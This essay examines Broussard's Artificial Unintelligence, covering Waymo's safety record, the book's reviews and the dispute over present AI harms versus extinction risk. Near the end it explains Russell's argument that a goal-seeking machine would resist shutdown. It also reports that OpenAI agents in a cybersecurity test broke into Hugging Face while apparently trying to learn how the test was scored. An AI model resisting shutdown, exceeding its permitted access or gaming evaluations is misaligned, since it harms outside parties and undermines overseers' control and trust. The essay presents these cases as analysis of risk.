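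Broussard ended her article by saying that every self-driving experiment so far had required "a driver and an engineer" on board, and that a pedestrian had died even with that precaution. But the Uber car in that crash had only one operator, because the company had removed the second. The NTSB concluded that this took away a layer of safety.

The claim was also out of date. *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (Krisher, 2017) reports that on 19 October 2017 Waymo began tests on public roads in Chandler, Arizona, with only an employee in the back seat. *Google's Waymo Is Launching a Driverless Ride-Hailing Service* (Korosec, 2017) describes it as the first company to do so. Until then, according to Consumer Reports, the main companies had kept a human monitor in the driver's seat. Broussard may have finished the book before the change, but the article appeared four months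 after the news. She wrote that "only a technochauvinist" would call it a success to need a driver and an engineer, but by then the leading company no longer needed the driver.

### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years after the book came out. It now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over that distance, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death.

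For the first figure, Waymo counts every crash that involved one of its cars and a reported injury, whoever was at fault. That comes to 0.67 crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure comes from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that federal regulators estimate go unreported. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about three-quarters lower. The method comes from Waymo's own research, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, most recently in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million miles. Anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

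The comparison has limits that Waymo mostly acknowledges. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, so the result does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, which makes it harder to draw firm conclusions from miles driven earlier.

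The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside research group, reached a similar conclusion after studying about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had in the same places. To make the records comparable, the researchers removed duplicates and judged which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 68 percent fewer crashes overall. The reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was slightly higher than for humans, though Waymo had driven few miles there. The study depends on mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Waymo's competitors do not publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can say whether their cars are as safe.

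The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, however, and its cars have had trouble there. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

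Waymo had already stopped freeway rides once in 2026, after similar incidents in the spring. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo recalls 3,900 self-driving vehicles over software flaw in construction zones* counts more than a dozen from early April. Waymo resumed the rides from late July, but between 1 October and 9 November its cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents. It then recalled all 4,488 vehicles in its fleet. Rivers reports that Waymo had no permanent fix by the end of November and was instead keeping the cars off freeways.

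A second recall on the same day concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision that occurred after something briefly blocked a car's view of the officer, and Waymo had already updated the software to address the problem. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have appeared in the injury figures even if those figures had covered freeways. They still give road workers in closed lanes good reason to worry.

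Broussard writes in the book that the self-driving car works well enough on "a clear day, an empty highway with recently painted lines". Waymo's experience has been almost the reverse, with its best-documented results in busy cities and a ban from California's freeways. Driverless taxis arrived in chosen areas quite soon, contrary to her forecast. Her forecast has so far been right about a car that can drive itself anywhere in any conditions, which the IIHS says does not yet exist.

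### Better trains?

A good safety record does not show that driverless cars are the best use of money. Broussard argued in The Atlantic that investing more in public transport is a straightforward way to deal with traffic. She had recently let three packed trains go by in San Francisco before she could squeeze into one. She thought technologists avoid such problems because the work takes years and involves government bureaucracy.

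Broussard has a strong case on congestion. A taxi with one passenger takes up the same road space with or without a driver, and it also has to travel empty between fares. But her crowded platform shows only that people wanted the trains. She doesn't compare what the same amount of money would achieve if spent on trains or on self-driving cars. Most of the money also couldn't be moved from one to the other, since Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and cancelling it would not build a subway. A city does face that choice when it decides how to use its own budget and road space. Half a million rides a week are evidence that people like the cars, but some of those passengers might have preferred a frequent train.

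### Should machines assist drivers or replace them?

Broussard wants "human-assistance systems" instead of "human-replacement systems". One version is called a human-in-the-loop system, in which a person remains an integral part of the operation. Uber's test car was such a system, and its human operator did not prevent the crash.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Someone who supervises a machine that nearly always works has little to do and little reason to expect an emergency, so their attention drifts. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving. The IIHS describes the same problem in ordinary cars with partial automation, where monotony makes drivers less attentive and many of them trust the system too much. Companies can reduce the risk, but the measures Uber adopted after the crash require more human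 labour than an ordinary taxi. Uber put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds, and limited time at the wheel to four hours a shift.

Keeping a person in the loop can also misplace blame. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator often takes responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, and newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which the operators needed to know. Elish opens with Uber's operator, who was then facing possible criminal charges. The operator bore some of the blame, since the NTSB thought she would probably have had time to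 react if she had been watching. But Uber had designed the car to rely on her in an emergency without warning her of one, and the company rarely checked whether she was paying attention.

This evidence counts against using people to supervise a machine that drives, but not against using machines to assist a human driver. Most of Broussard's own examples are of the second kind: parking cameras, an alarm for drivers who stray from their lane, and a device that blocks the driver's phone. Volvo's emergency braking, which would probably have saved Herzberg, is the same kind of system. Her proposal is good in that form, but unlike a driverless taxi, it still leaves drunk and exhausted people at the wheel.

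Waymo's figures don't show which approach would save more lives, because they compare its cars with everyone on the road, including people in old cars without such aids. A fairer test would compare them with the newest human-driven cars, including those with inattentive drivers. Waymo has worked with the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison of this kind using insurance claims.

Waymo has not removed people entirely either. Remote staff can step in when a car has trouble, and Reimer told Sataua that "it is not autonomous driving" because so many people work behind the scenes. Broussard had quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier making much the same point about the people who keep the cars' map data up to date. These jobs suit human attention better than Uber's did. A remote worker can help a car stuck behind a fallen tree but could not be expected to brake for a pedestrian a second away, so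 the car has to do that without help.

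## How was the book received, and where does it stand in the dispute over AGI risk?

The book's first reviewers mainly praised Broussard's explanations. They also accepted its verdict on driverless cars, which they could not yet check against a Waymo safety record. John Gilbey, who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, wrote in *Times Higher Education* that Broussard's experience as a coder gave the book a depth missing from some rival titles (Gilbey, 2018). He made no serious complaint and thought the book "deserves to become a classic" and, even more, that people should read and debate it.

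Nikita Aggarwal, a lawyer at Oxford, was almost as warm in the LSE Review of Books (*Book Review*, 2019) but found the book's tone sometimes moralistic. Aggarwal thought Broussard perhaps blamed Silicon Valley too much for wider injustices, citing her claim that the Valley's drug culture fuelled the national opioid crisis. That criticism is fair, and it also applies to Broussard's remarks elsewhere about the internet and inequality.

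Aggarwal added that scientific readers might find the technical accounts too simple, because the book does not explicitly cover methods such as transfer learning, in which programmers reuse what a model learned from one task for another. Aggarwal excused this in a book for non-technical readers, but the omission matters more now because developers build general-purpose chatbots in much this way, training one model on a vast body of text and then adapting it to many uses.

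Heath wished that Broussard had gone further in criticising standardised tests and the quantification of education. Broussard mostly examines whether pupils have the books they need to pass the tests, and a tougher critique would have questioned the value of the tests themselves. But Heath accepted Broussard's weakly supported claim that poor textbook records lower test scores. The reviewers also disagreed about the book's audience. Heath thought it best suited to readers with some background in coding, while Gilbey thought it assumed little prior knowledge.

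The book won two prizes in 2019. The Association of American Publishers gave it a PROSE Award as the year's best book in computing and information sciences, and the Society for the History of Technology gave it the Sally Hacker Prize, which honours scholarship that reaches a broad audience. The Hacker jury praised Broussard for showing how AI had repeatedly fallen short of its public promises, and how those promises hurt workers who keep hearing that AI will soon do their jobs. It also stressed the human labour that goes into training the systems and correcting their racist, sexist and classist results. The jury called the book "a model for how to integrate the history of technology with current concerns". Its judgment was reasonable for the record up to 2019, but past broken promises are only weak evidence that later ones will also be broken.

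The book also reached policymakers. Broussard testified before a congressional task force on AI in 2019 and 2021, and she reports that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told her the book had helped them learn the subject. Some University of Pennsylvania students who had read the book tried to turn her textbook software into a commercial product.

### *Coded Bias* and *More than a Glitch*

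Audiences asked Broussard most about "People Problems", the chapter on Minsky and his circle. She discussed the chapter's ideas in *Coded Bias*, an Emmy-nominated documentary released on Netflix in 2021. The film is about *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies faces by gender. The software worked better on light skin than on dark skin, and on men than on women. The film also features Safiya Noble, Cathy O'Neil and Virginia Eubanks, who have all written about the harms of automated decisions.

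Broussard's curiosity about why the chapter had resonated led to her next book, *More than a Glitch* (MIT Press, 2023). In it, she argues that when technology reinforces inequality, people should treat the problem as a sign that the system needs redesigning rather than dismiss it as a glitch, a passing fault that developers can ignore.

One of her best examples is a formula for estimating kidney health, which she described in The Markup's *Confronting the Biases Embedded in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Doctors used the result to decide when a patient joined the transplant list. The formula was based on the assumption that Black people have more muscle than white people, so white patients reached the list sooner. An AI system that relied on those results would repeat the bias, however well its programmers wrote the code. The soap dispenser that failed to detect dark skin, an example she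 reuses, is weaker support for her argument because the manufacturer could have fixed it with a better sensor and brief testing.

After treatment for breast cancer, she also ran her own mammograms through an open-source program, which circled an "area of concern" and gave a score between zero and one. She told Vo (2023), in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, that the program worked but that she had expected something closer to a doctor's diagnosis. One patient's scans cannot measure a program's accuracy, but her reaction illustrates that even someone who has spent years warning about inflated expectations of AI can expect too much of a product.

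Broussard considers *More than a Glitch* the more critical of her two books. In *Artificial Unintelligence* she mostly asks whether a computer is the right tool for the task. In the later book she argues that some algorithms should be scrapped because they single out certain groups, and that making them more inclusive would not solve the problem.

### Present harms first

*More than a Glitch* came out in March 2023. Two months later, some 350 technology leaders and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Vo asked Broussard about it, she said conversations should centre on "the real harms that are being experienced by real people every day". She mentioned a Rotterdam algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, which she said had merely picked out recent immigrants, and racially biased programs that predict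 reoffending.

Many writers on AI ethics share this position. They argue that biased decisions, surveillance and bad automation already hurt identifiable people, whereas extinction is speculative, and that regulators have limited time and money. Many add that talk of AGI serves the companies that sell AI, because saying a product might end the world makes it seem very powerful. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, argue that both boosters and people who warn of existential risk (human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) reinforce this image of AI.

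In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna describe a US Senate forum in late 2023 where Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will bring catastrophe. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna call such numbers fantasy and "a ruse to keep us focused on imaginary scenarios". They contrast the numbers with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a thief. Broussard also tells Williams's story in *More than a Glitch*.

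Bender and Hanna also reject the term "AI", which they call marketing. They prefer to ask what a product automates, such as a decision about bail or the transcription of speech. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping them makes each seem cleverer than it is. Judging each technology separately is good advice for a city council considering a fraud detector, since a chatbot's fluency is no evidence of the detector's accuracy. But the argument is less convincing for recent models, because a single chatbot can now translate, write programs and describe photographs.

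Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, share Broussard's dislike of hype but classify AI differently. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they reserve the term "snake oil" for AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". They apply it mainly to software sold as able to predict people's futures, such as how a job applicant will perform. They take generative AI, which produces text and images, more seriously, although they also document its harms. Narayanan told WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, that automated hiring cannot remove human judgment, only hide it "behind this veil of technology". Broussard makes much the same point when she says that data are socially constructed.

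In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. Bender and Hanna disagree with them about the technology as well as the tone. Narayanan and Kapoor think some of it works, while Bender and Hanna regard the whole category as a con.

Broussard falls somewhere between them. She told Vo that people who make technology like to portray it as mysterious and powerful, partly to persuade others to spend more on it. This is close to Bender and Hanna's complaint, but she did not apply it to the extinction statement or call the statement a ruse. She described large language models as "an impressive scientific achievement" that everybody should learn about and use without fear. But she expected less from these models than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and said that no new technology trend would change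 everything fundamentally.

### What Broussard says about AGI and generative AI

Broussard's clearest statement on existential risk is an aside in her 2025 thesis. Google's NotebookLM had summarised her first book as expressing hope for a future in which technology "enhances, rather than threatens, our lives". Broussard objected to the word "threatens" and wrote that her usual message is the opposite, that AI is "not an existential threat, merely another technology". In support, she quoted her 2018 explanation of how software recommends songs, a process she had called "procedural and unthreatening". That description fits a song recommender, but a system can be both procedural and dangerous, as missile guidance software is.

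She based her view of generative AI on using it as well as on principle. In 2023, she told Vo that language models were fun for the first 20 minutes and probably useful for something, though she did not yet know what. She also criticised them for being frozen in time, since the free version of ChatGPT then had no information from after September 2021. Developers have since eased that limit by letting models search the web.

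In October 2024, Broussard asked NotebookLM to summarise all 13 parts of *Artificial Unintelligence*. She found a few of the summaries close to adequate, but the repetitive style bored her, and the footnotes she clicked led to unrelated passages. She concluded that generative AI "has a long way to go in generating anything but mediocre prose". Earlier that year, she had worked with her students and the news organisation Proof News to test five leading chatbots on the American presidential election. It took 26 people a combined 320 hours to establish that the chatbots gave inaccurate information more than half the time.

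Both tests were fair checks of products that companies were offering to the public. But they measured reliability, and an unreliable system can still be very capable. They also predate the models of 2026.

### Is general AI still imaginary?

In 2018, Broussard treated general AI as a dream that computer scientists had given up in the 1990s. But Gilbey recalls hearing at least one of them, Minsky, argue for it in Silicon Valley in 2009, on an occasion when Google's co-founder Larry Page promoted narrow AI.

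As of 2026, there is still no evidence that any AI system has the sentience Broussard included in general AI. But the range of things AI can do has changed completely since she wrote the book.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that the problem is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP question. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs establish that the arithmetic needed to calculate the permanent grows unmanageably as the table gets larger, although the arithmetic for the similar-looking determinant stays manageable.

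A specialised program might do that and nothing else, so the range of tasks a single model can handle is better evidence of breadth. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was not built specially for physics or for Napoleonic ciphers. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) gave it 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 of the final answers right. An engineer also used it to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, according to AFP (October 2026) in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*.

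Narayanan and Kapoor's "ladder of generality" describes such a model better than Broussard's two categories do. Each rung is a more flexible way of computing than the one below, from special-purpose hardware through programmable computers and machine learning to models that follow instructions in ordinary language. Researchers can disagree about whether the current rung counts as AGI, but the field no longer divides sharply into dreams and reality.

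### Danger without sentience

Broussard often uses the Terminator to explain what AI is not. Researchers who worry about existential risk mostly agree that the Terminator is a bad guide, because their argument requires a capable system with a badly specified goal, not a machine that becomes conscious and hates people.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sets out the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). Suppose a machine chooses whichever actions best achieve its goal, and its designers left something people care about out of that goal. A weak machine will do little damage, but a more capable one can find more ways to reach the goal, including ways its designers would have forbidden had they thought of them. Some steps, such as avoiding being switched off, help with almost any goal. In Russell's example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from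 switching it off, even if it has no feelings about its own survival, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

There is now a real case of AI systems pursuing a goal by means nobody wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. This supports the claim that harmful behaviour does not require sentience. But the break-in was far less serious than extinction, and it does not show that developers will be unable to control stronger systems.

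It also gives no basis for calculating p(doom). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the odds of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement, told Fortune (2026) only that the probability is "not zero" and that "anything beyond that is just me guessing". Bender and Hanna are right that these figures are not measurements, but that is no reason to think the true risk is small. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it has an interest in sounding powerful.

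In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (May 2026), Bender and Hanna mocked a panel on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, is on the same side of the dispute but told WIRED in November 2026 that there are real concerns about AI safety as well as "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the institute's *Press Archives*. She recommended established risk assessment methods for dealing with them. The Hugging Face break-in is one of the real concerns, since it happened to an actual company.

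### Do extinction warnings distract people?

The argument for putting present harms first is stronger if warnings about extinction distract people from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about various risks.

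The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it but, at least in the short run, no less worried about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as evidence against distraction among individuals, but points out that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This gap is important because Bender and Hanna's example was a Senate forum. A senator who spends an afternoon on p(doom) cannot spend it on facial recognition, even if the senator cares about both. The same review reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Settling that would require tracking what legislators and funders did before and after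 the warnings became prominent, rather than surveying headline readers.

The two concerns are also less separate than the dispute makes them seem. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present social and political harms could worsen other existential risks, even if nobody ever builds an AGI. On this view, work on today's systems is partly work on existential risk. The connection is plausible, but the paper describes possible mechanisms without estimating how much they matter.

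### Where the two sides agree

The two sides' proposals overlap more than their rhetoric does. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, as well as independent auditing and liability when AI causes harm. Bender, Gebru and two colleagues condemned the letter's "fearmongering" in a reply but agreed with some of its recommendations. They too wanted companies to be accountable for what their products produce.

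Broussard also supports outside testing. She told The Markup that she is "a big fan of algorithmic audits" and that they need to happen both inside and outside companies. Her audits test for discrimination, while METR's evaluations test for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The two kinds of tester therefore need different skills, and they may compete for the same money. But both need access to systems that companies would rather keep private and the freedom to publish what they find.
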